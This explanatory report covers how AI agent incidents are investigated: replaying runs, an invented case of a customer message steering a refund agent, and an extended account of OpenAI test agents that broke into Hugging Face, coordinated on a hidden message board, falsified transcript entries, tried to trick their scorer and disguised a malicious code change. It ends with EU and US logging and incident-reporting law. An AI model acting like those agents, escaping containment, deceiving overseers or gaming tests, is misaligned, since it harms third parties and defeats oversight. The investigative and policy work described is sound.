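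The retailer may not have the trace, because providers of closed models often withhold it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of attempts to steer agents' choices, had to ask such models for a public explanation of how they had ranked products. In a small sample of 83, when an explanation treated a planted idea as neutral, the ranking had in fact moved about half the time. If the retailer asks its agent the next morning why it paid order 58213, the answer deserves even less weight than a trace from the night itself, because it is new text written after the event.

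### Replaying the run

Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark around this method in *ReplayRCA*, using the simulated back office of an online retailer. For 62 failed runs, they restored the software to its exact state before a chosen step and replaced the agent's action with one proposed by another AI model. The same agent then continued five times from the replacement action and, for comparison, five times from its original action.

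A single good rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change made the difference, so comparison with reruns of the original action is essential. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur. The best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the comparison runs, but there were five failures that no model could repair.

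In one case, the agent handled a late-delivery claim in 44 steps and failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and four or five of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original e-mail. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none from the original step. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and no continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original amount. Changes at two different steps could therefore repair the same run. A successful repair shows that a change at that step helps, but Canale and Soulis accept that the failure may have begun elsewhere.

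Replays vary because a language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "refund", with a score of 2, and "escalate", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent writes "refund" 73% of the time and "escalate" 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, can make those choices repeatable.

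Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, small differences in arithmetic can change the result. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A provider's computers may add in a different order depending on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later token is then generated from different text. If each step in a 44-step run had a 98% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat exactly about 41% of the time.

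Replay therefore requires far more than the guardrail log. Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep the model's complete inputs, the exact model and system version, the temperature and seed, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Investigators may also need the scaffolding code and the original runtime environment. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis rerun the recorded actions and check that every tool response matches the original byte for byte.

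Recorded tool responses are enough for a replay only while the agent repeats its original steps. If it looks up a different order, the recording won't contain the response, so the investigator needs a working copy of the order database as it stood that night. The copy of the refund tool must also be disconnected from the real payment service, or the replay will pay customers again.

Rerunning the case is harder once the provider has retired the model, because an outside investigator then needs the provider to have kept the model's files and to agree to run them. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programs, such as on-site access or a special interface. If the model is open-weight, the retailer can keep its own copy, along with the software that ran it.

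Testing the successor model shows only whether that model would make the mistake. Results can differ sharply between models. On 20 late-delivery tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 failures consistent enough for Canale and Soulis to use. Qwen 3.8 Flash, with three first attempts at each of 70 such tasks, including those 20, produced none. If the refund agent's model is gone and its successor handles the message correctly, the message may still have misled the old model. The investigator then has to rely on the transcript and any tests run before the old model was withdrawn.

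### The refund agent with and without the message

Suppose the €240 refund was one of the invented retailer's six wrong ones, and the transcript contains a message in which the customer falsely claims that a supervisor had already agreed to it. The model is still available, so the investigator restores the agent's state and runs it 50 times with the message in its context and 50 times without. A run counts as wrong if the agent requests the refund, regardless of whether an approver would have allowed it.

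| | Wrong refund | No wrong refund | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the message | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Without the message | 2 | 48 | 0.04 |

At the rate without the message, about 2 of the 20 wrong refunds in the top row would have happened anyway. The other 18 are the excess. As a share of all wrong refunds with the message, this is the excess fraction:

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{0.40-0.04}{0.40}=90\%$$

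Here $p_1$ is the rate with the message and $p_0$ the rate without it.

The investigator wants the chance that the message was necessary, meaning that a run which went wrong with the message would have gone right without it. Imagine that each run could happen both ways. Let $a$ be the share of runs that go wrong either way, $b$ the share that go wrong only with the message, and $c$ the share that go wrong only without it. Then $p_1=a+b$ and $p_0=a+c$, and the chance of necessity is

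$$PN=\frac{b}{a+b}=\frac{p_1-a}{p_1}$$

The experiment doesn't reveal $a$, because no run happens both ways. But $a$ can't be larger than $p_0$, so

$$PN\ge\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Three different mixtures of runs would all produce the observed rates of 40% and 4%.

| Assumption | Wrong either way | Wrong only with the message | Wrong only without it | Chance the message was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
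| The message never prevents a wrong refund | 4% | 36% | 0% | 90% |
| Outcomes with and without it are unrelated | 1.6% | 38.4% | 2.4% | 96% |
| No run goes wrong both ways | 0% | 40% | 4% | 100% |

The excess fraction is therefore a lower bound on the chance of necessity, and the two are equal if the message never prevents a wrong refund. This bound assumes that the replay matches that night's conditions, including the model version, instructions, settings and data. It also assumes that the runs are independent, with no memory carried from one to the next, and that the two groups differ only in the message. Deleting the message might remove the order number or shorten the context, so replacing it with a harmless message of similar length and the same order number would make a better comparison.

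The message almost certainly has an effect under replay, because chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. The size of the effect is less clear. With only 50 runs in each group, a rough 95% interval for the excess fraction of 90% runs from 59% to 98%. With 500 runs in each group and the same rates, it would narrow to about 84% to 94%.

The replay result still supports only an inference about the refund on 12 November. That inference assumes the run was typical of those that went wrong when the message was present, and other evidence may show that it wasn't. If the transcript shows that the agent requested the refund before it opened the message, the message can't have caused the request, whatever the replay showed. The case that the message caused the request is stronger if the trace repeats the false claim about the supervisor just before it.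 Pustozerova and colleagues likewise treat reproducing an incident and producing forensic evidence for legal proceedings as separate goals.

The message's excess fraction of 90% doesn't mean that it was nine-tenths of the cause. The agent resisted the message in 30 of 50 runs, so the message wasn't enough on its own. Suppose the investigator leaves the message in and adds an instruction to check the return record before every refund, and the rate of wrong refunds again falls from 40% to 4%. The missing instruction then also has an excess fraction of 90%. The message and the missing instruction can both have been necessary for the same refund, so their percentages don't have to add up to 100%, and an investigator can't use them to divide the blame between the customer who wrote the message and the retailer that left out the instruction.

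## Reading very large logs and letting outsiders in

A person could read the invented retailer's 2,000 log entries in a few days. Larger deployments can produce more text than anyone could read in a working lifetime, and the company that ran the agents usually holds all of it. Investigators faced both problems in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

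OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, to examine how the agents behaved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI had run the test without the guardrails it uses in its products, so the main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another on an improvised message board.

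### Alerts before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal server. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

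Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, but connecting them to the break-in required records from both companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

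After the incident, OpenAI ran one of its product guardrails, which reviews risky tool calls, over some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also believes that its current monitor of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It gives no false-alarm rate for either. More detection might not have been enough, since the responders on 27 June had an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI addresses this more directly with a new rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

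The response to the outage may also have destroyed some evidence. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh server, and it told the investigators that the switch had erased all messages on the earlier board. However, OpenAI writes in its own report that responders had preserved the old server's storage the day before. If so, the messages may still exist, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

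### Testing whether the data were complete

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff selected it. The first set grew to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion.

To test this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

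| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated share of the activity | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | not yet tested | a first, tentative draft |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% | approximate times; tracing messages to their authors |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a bit over 90% | a full chronology; the discovery of falsified entries |

The investigators repeated the test on the final set. An AI system searched every transcript for the source of 100 random messages, excluding files. For 93 of them, it found the exact action that sent the message. It attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the action. In some of these six cases the transcript ended before the agent sent the message, and in others a restart of the agent's environment had erased that part of the record.

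The investigators concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity. Both figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of 100 messages. One of those messages was unattributed, so by the sampling rule given earlier, up to about 4.7% of all the messages could have come from agents outside the set. The investigators found the exact action for 93 of the 100, which is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

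In a separate calculation, the investigators estimated that 3% to 4% of activity was lost to restarts. Their first estimate was 7.5%, which they judged too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction.

The test also measured only messages, so it can't show what share of the agents' other actions the transcripts contain. The sample came from the main board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same server. The investigators found that estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

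The investigators also could not be certain that the board's contents were original. By 19 July, agents had enough access to the server that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators found attempts to do this but none that succeeded, and they thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the contents OpenAI copied.

They did find falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. The recorded command or output in these entries did not match what had happened. All of them were small, obvious tests by the agents. More skillful falsification would have been harder to find, and a hash chain wouldn't have exposed it.

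OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Comparing OpenAI's log of one of the 96 runs with the investigators' transcript of it would help settle the question.

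### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so they built an estimate from the transcripts themselves. Agents had sometimes learned the real time from a tool, for example by asking the computer for the date. The investigators used these as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly. If entry $a$ has the known time $t_a$ and entry $b$ the known time $t_b$, the estimate for entry $k$ between them is

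$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

Suppose entry 100 happened at 14:00 and entry 160 at 14:30. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. The method treats every entry as taking equally long, so it fails if one command ran for 20 minutes and the rest took seconds.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighboring known times. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test provides little evidence about the error in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the interpolated estimates among them were within a few minutes of the exact times.

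That is accurate enough to show the day, and usually the hour, when the agents began a new activity, but not the order of two events a few seconds apart. In the retailer's log, J. Moreau's approval came two seconds before the payment service accepted the request, so an error of 12 seconds could reverse their order.

### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish. OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute with its models, and had raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. Processing 2.6 billion tokens once would take at least 65 minutes at the first limit and at least 6.5 minutes at the second.

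The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behavior, such as altering records or trying to warn a human. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated them from 1 to 5. A second AI system read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote a summary. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the AI systems produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of some searches.

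The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. A later search found 96 affected transcripts but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that started the main board, so the 7% figure is probably too low. There were also false alarms in the search for agents that had considered warning a human, where only three to six of the ten hits were genuine.

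Results also depended on the exact instructions given to the AI reader, so a percentage from one means little without them. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some tampering with the test's scoring, gave about 50%.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

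GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. But they didn't have time to read the logs by hand, and they also misread things themselves. For two visits they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

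A second, different reader can help estimate how much the first one missed. If the first finds $n_1$ genuine cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases are on both lists, the total is approximately

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reader finds 96 falsified transcripts, another finds 80, and 64 are on both lists (these figures are invented). Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 120. The readers have found 112 between them, so about eight remain. The formula assumes that the readers miss cases independently. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The second reader should therefore be a model from another developer, and people should check a random sample of passages that neither reader flagged.

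### What the records established

The records clearly show the scale, sequence and coordination of the incident. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board. The first message on it dates from the evening of 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face accelerated on 11 July, and early on 12 July many of the agents stopped. Agents assigned one another work, asked for help and shared files. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

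Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The message count comes mostly from the board itself. The copy had about 1.2 million relevant entries, but most were fragments of files, so counting each entry as a message would have inflated the total about seventeenfold. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on an AI reader's classification of the transcripts. The evidence for the agents' motives comes from their reasoning traces, which can omit real influences. The most common stated reason for the attack was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to trick it.

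The causes remained much less certain. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Impossible tasks probably pushed agents toward cheating. But agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task may keep working for longer. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the agents while varying difficulty and time independently.

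The investigators couldn't do those reruns because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from testing explanations. The investigators also never learned why so many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

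### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behavior, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces in their private report, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so they paraphrased others.

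METR had wanted a broader inquiry. In July it called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these should establish, among other things, what safeguards were active. METR's proposal also covered whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. The agreement with OpenAI left out those last three questions.

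Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, supplies the data, edits the text and decides whether to invite the same people again. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had limited the scope, withheld the internal model and failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The investigators did find that nearly 10% of the activity was missing from their data, partly because of restarts and transcripts that ended early, but they didn't establish that OpenAI had lost all of it.

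In early September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested in August. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports of restrictions on independent auditing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents and contained no code from the incident, while Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems.

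The investigators reply that OpenAI was forthcoming. It gave them unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers and invited them back twice. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also state that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, except those noted in their report. They think the exercise sets an "excellent precedent". These terms were better than those of an earlier review, for which METR (2025) signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval of the published text.

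But the investigators also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their main findings.

Those findings deserve considerable trust within the agreed scope, mainly because the investigators tested OpenAI's first dataset, found that most of the relevant activity was missing, and obtained a better one. No outsider tested OpenAI's data on the excluded questions. For example, OpenAI reports that it used AI to review millions of its own training and test runs and found that cheating had increased during training. That may well be right, but outsiders can't yet check it. The critics are right that OpenAI allowed an independent reading of only part of its records, which falls short of an independent investigation of the incident.

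### Records that OpenAI did not control

In September, outsiders uncovered more activity by OpenAI's agents without needing the company's permission. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

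Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes six independent investigations that found agents using more than ten further undisclosed websites, beyond that wiki, for unauthorized communication. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. The company acknowledged the need for more transparency and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

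A website's edit history can show what an agent posted and when, and the agent's developer can't redact it. Investigators still need the company's transcripts and internal messages to work out why the agent posted and who at the company knew.

### The comparison with air accidents

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared OpenAI's limits on the investigation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry, which he said would infuriate the public. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates aircraft crashes, decides what to examine and can compel companies to hand over records. Manufacturers contribute engineers and technical knowledge, but the board determines the probable cause and publishes its own report.

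That system would have made a clear difference here, because a board could have covered more dates and questions once it learned of earlier and later activity, and it could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the internal model for controlled tests. It would still have depended on OpenAI's engineers to explain the data, much as air accident investigators consult manufacturers. It would also have had worse records than those investigators do, because airliners carry standardized recorders whose data investigators can place on a common timeline, while OpenAI's transcripts didn't give the time of each action.

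Air accident practice also suggests a compromise on publishing logs. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't release cockpit voice recordings to the public, but it can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. An AI accident board could read complete transcripts in private and publish the passages that support its findings, leaving out credentials, attack methods and personal data. Readers would then have to trust the board, rather than the company under investigation, to choose the passages.

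## What the law requires to be recorded and reported

US air accident investigators can rely on flight recorders because the law requires airlines to carry them. Two kinds of legal duty could serve a similar purpose for AI agents. A recording duty requires a company to keep logs whether or not anything goes wrong, while a reporting duty requires it to tell an authority about certain incidents, whatever records it has. Many companies have only one of these duties. In December 2026, most companies that use agents, including the invented retailer, probably have neither under any law written for AI.

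### Which agents the EU's logging rules cover

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as decisions. A refund agent easily fits this definition. However, the Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Most of these are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs approval from an outside body.

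Issuing refunds for a shop isn't on the list. If the retailer let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, by estimating whether they can repay, the agent would probably become high-risk. If the retailer made this change of purpose itself, the Act would also treat the retailer as the provider, which has heavier duties. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

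The logging duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons lawmakers gave were delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

A system already on the EU market before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The regulation leaves unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying language model counts as a significant change, but a provider that did so would probably find it hard to defend still claiming the exemption.

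The Omnibus removed AI in machinery, such as an agent that performs a safety function for warehouse robots, from the Act's main rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, including those on keeping logs and reporting incidents. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the logs must contain and who keeps them

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider follow its performance after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

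The article lists specific log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Companies can mistake this list for a general minimum. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide, presents all four items as requirements for every high-risk system. The list would also suit an AI agent poorly, because it has no field for the action taken.

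For every other system, engineers have to work out what to log from the purposes of logging. The appliedAI Institute suggests that an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output, can serve all three purposes. The institute also suggests recording training runs and dataset versions, so that someone can trace unwanted behavior to the data behind it. A guardrail log would be a partial inference log at best, because it omits the model's inputs.

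Article 12 doesn't mention denied actions, but it arguably covers them indirectly, because fifty blocked attempts to pay the same account can reveal a risk. A provider could reply that the guardrail worked and the risk never arose. Reading the article to include denied actions fits its purpose better, but nobody can test that reading in court before the duty applies. The IETF's draft on agent authorization explicitly requires each audit event to include the decision on the requested action, but the draft isn't binding.

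Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate automatically, to the extent that they control those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article extends this period when an incident occurs.

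These articles also leave a gap when a deployer buys an agent from one company and puts another company's guardrail in front of it, because the guardrail's log might not count as a log that the high-risk system generated. In that case, the deployer would have to keep the agent's event log for six months but could delete the guardrail's record of allowed and denied calls after one month. The guardrail's supplier may also hold the only copy of that record, so a careful deployer would use the contract to set how long the record is kept and how the deployer can access it.

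### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which has no minimum loss. The system must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
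- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The provider of a high-risk system reports an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, in the country where it occurred. The European Commission's current text of *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which roughly means a breach of people's rights across several member states.

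A reasonable likelihood is a much lower standard than proof. An "allow" entry for a harmful action and a matching entry in an outside ledger could be enough to require a report long before anyone has replayed the run, so the provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must make the report itself. The phrase "where applicable" leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the 15-day reporting period. Suppose a deployer discovers an incident on 12 November and tells the provider on 20 November. The report is due on 27 November if the period starts when the deployer discovers the incident, which leaves the provider a week, or on 5 December if it starts when the provider learns of it. It is safer for the provider to work to the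 earlier date and require deployers to pass on incidents within a day or two.

The guardrail log can show when an action happened, but usually not when anyone realized it was harmful. An escalation is a partial exception. If a reviewer rejected an obviously dangerous request on Monday, a regulator might argue that the company knew of the problem from Monday, even if management didn't hear about it until Friday.

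After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. The rule applies to the provider's investigation, so it doesn't clearly stop a deployer from replacing a guardrail policy the next morning. It also doesn't mention log deletion, so an investigator who wants refunds-14 and its log preserved would need a separate instruction to the company that holds them.

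The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that authorities may order measures, including product recalls, within seven days of receiving a report. Some providers of Annex III systems, probably including banks, already owe equivalent reports under other EU law. They have to report an incident in such a system under Article 73 only if the incident breaches fundamental-rights obligations.

The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define this class apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The more natural reading is that the duty covers almost no systems until then. The Commission's guidance on the article is also late. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting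 template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### Providers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations belongs to this class. Under the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must record serious incidents and report what they know about them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay".

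The Act doesn't define "undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for providers that sign it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets limits of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for deaths. Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

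The code comes closer than Article 12 to requiring the evidence an investigator needs. An incident report should include a root cause analysis covering the inputs that contributed to the harmful output and any failure or circumvention of safety measures. Signatories also keep their incident documentation for at least five years. They could not explain how a guardrail failed without some record of its decisions, but the code lets signatories choose the form of that record.

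Deciding what a provider has to report is harder. The Act takes its definition of a serious incident from the rules for AI systems, and "property" in that definition appears to mean physical objects, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. A hacking attack that damages nothing physical might fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that this should also cover a model that attacks somebody else's systems. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind the courts.

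It is even less certain whether the reporting rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July break-in probably fell outside the rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. LawAI replies that one of the models involved was released to the public during the incident, and that the duty to report covers incidents that a marketed model indirectly contributed to. OpenAI did report the break-in. LawAI's argument is reasonable for that case, but it wouldn't clearly apply if every model involved were unreleased.

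Reporting rules also leave a gap for incidents without measurable harm. When OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki, TNW pointed out that unintended model behavior has no obvious reporting deadline if nothing was stolen or damaged. Such near misses are common in guardrail logs, where each correct "deny" may be one.

The AI Office has some ways to get records that companies don't volunteer. The Omnibus lets it order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance for AI systems under its direct supervision, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Such an order works like a legal hold, a duty to stop deleting records that may be needed in a dispute. The Office can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked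 OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours and has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

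Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, as does Illinois's SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how high the threshold is. Three of the four categories require actual harm:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
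- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury

The fourth category covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would have to analyze an incident in some depth before knowing whether the law required a report. As Arnold and Llerena argue, the law should require the report before this analysis, because the report's purpose is to produce that information.

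SB 53 does not require a log, and an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description in plain language. LawAI notes that follow-up reports are optional and that California's Office of Emergency Services has no specific power to require a technical investigation. It proposes amending the law so that developers must report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, even if no harm results, and must preserve evidence of an incident for five years. California may move in this direction, since the governor's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents.

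Federal policy could limit these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports, and override state law on three functions.

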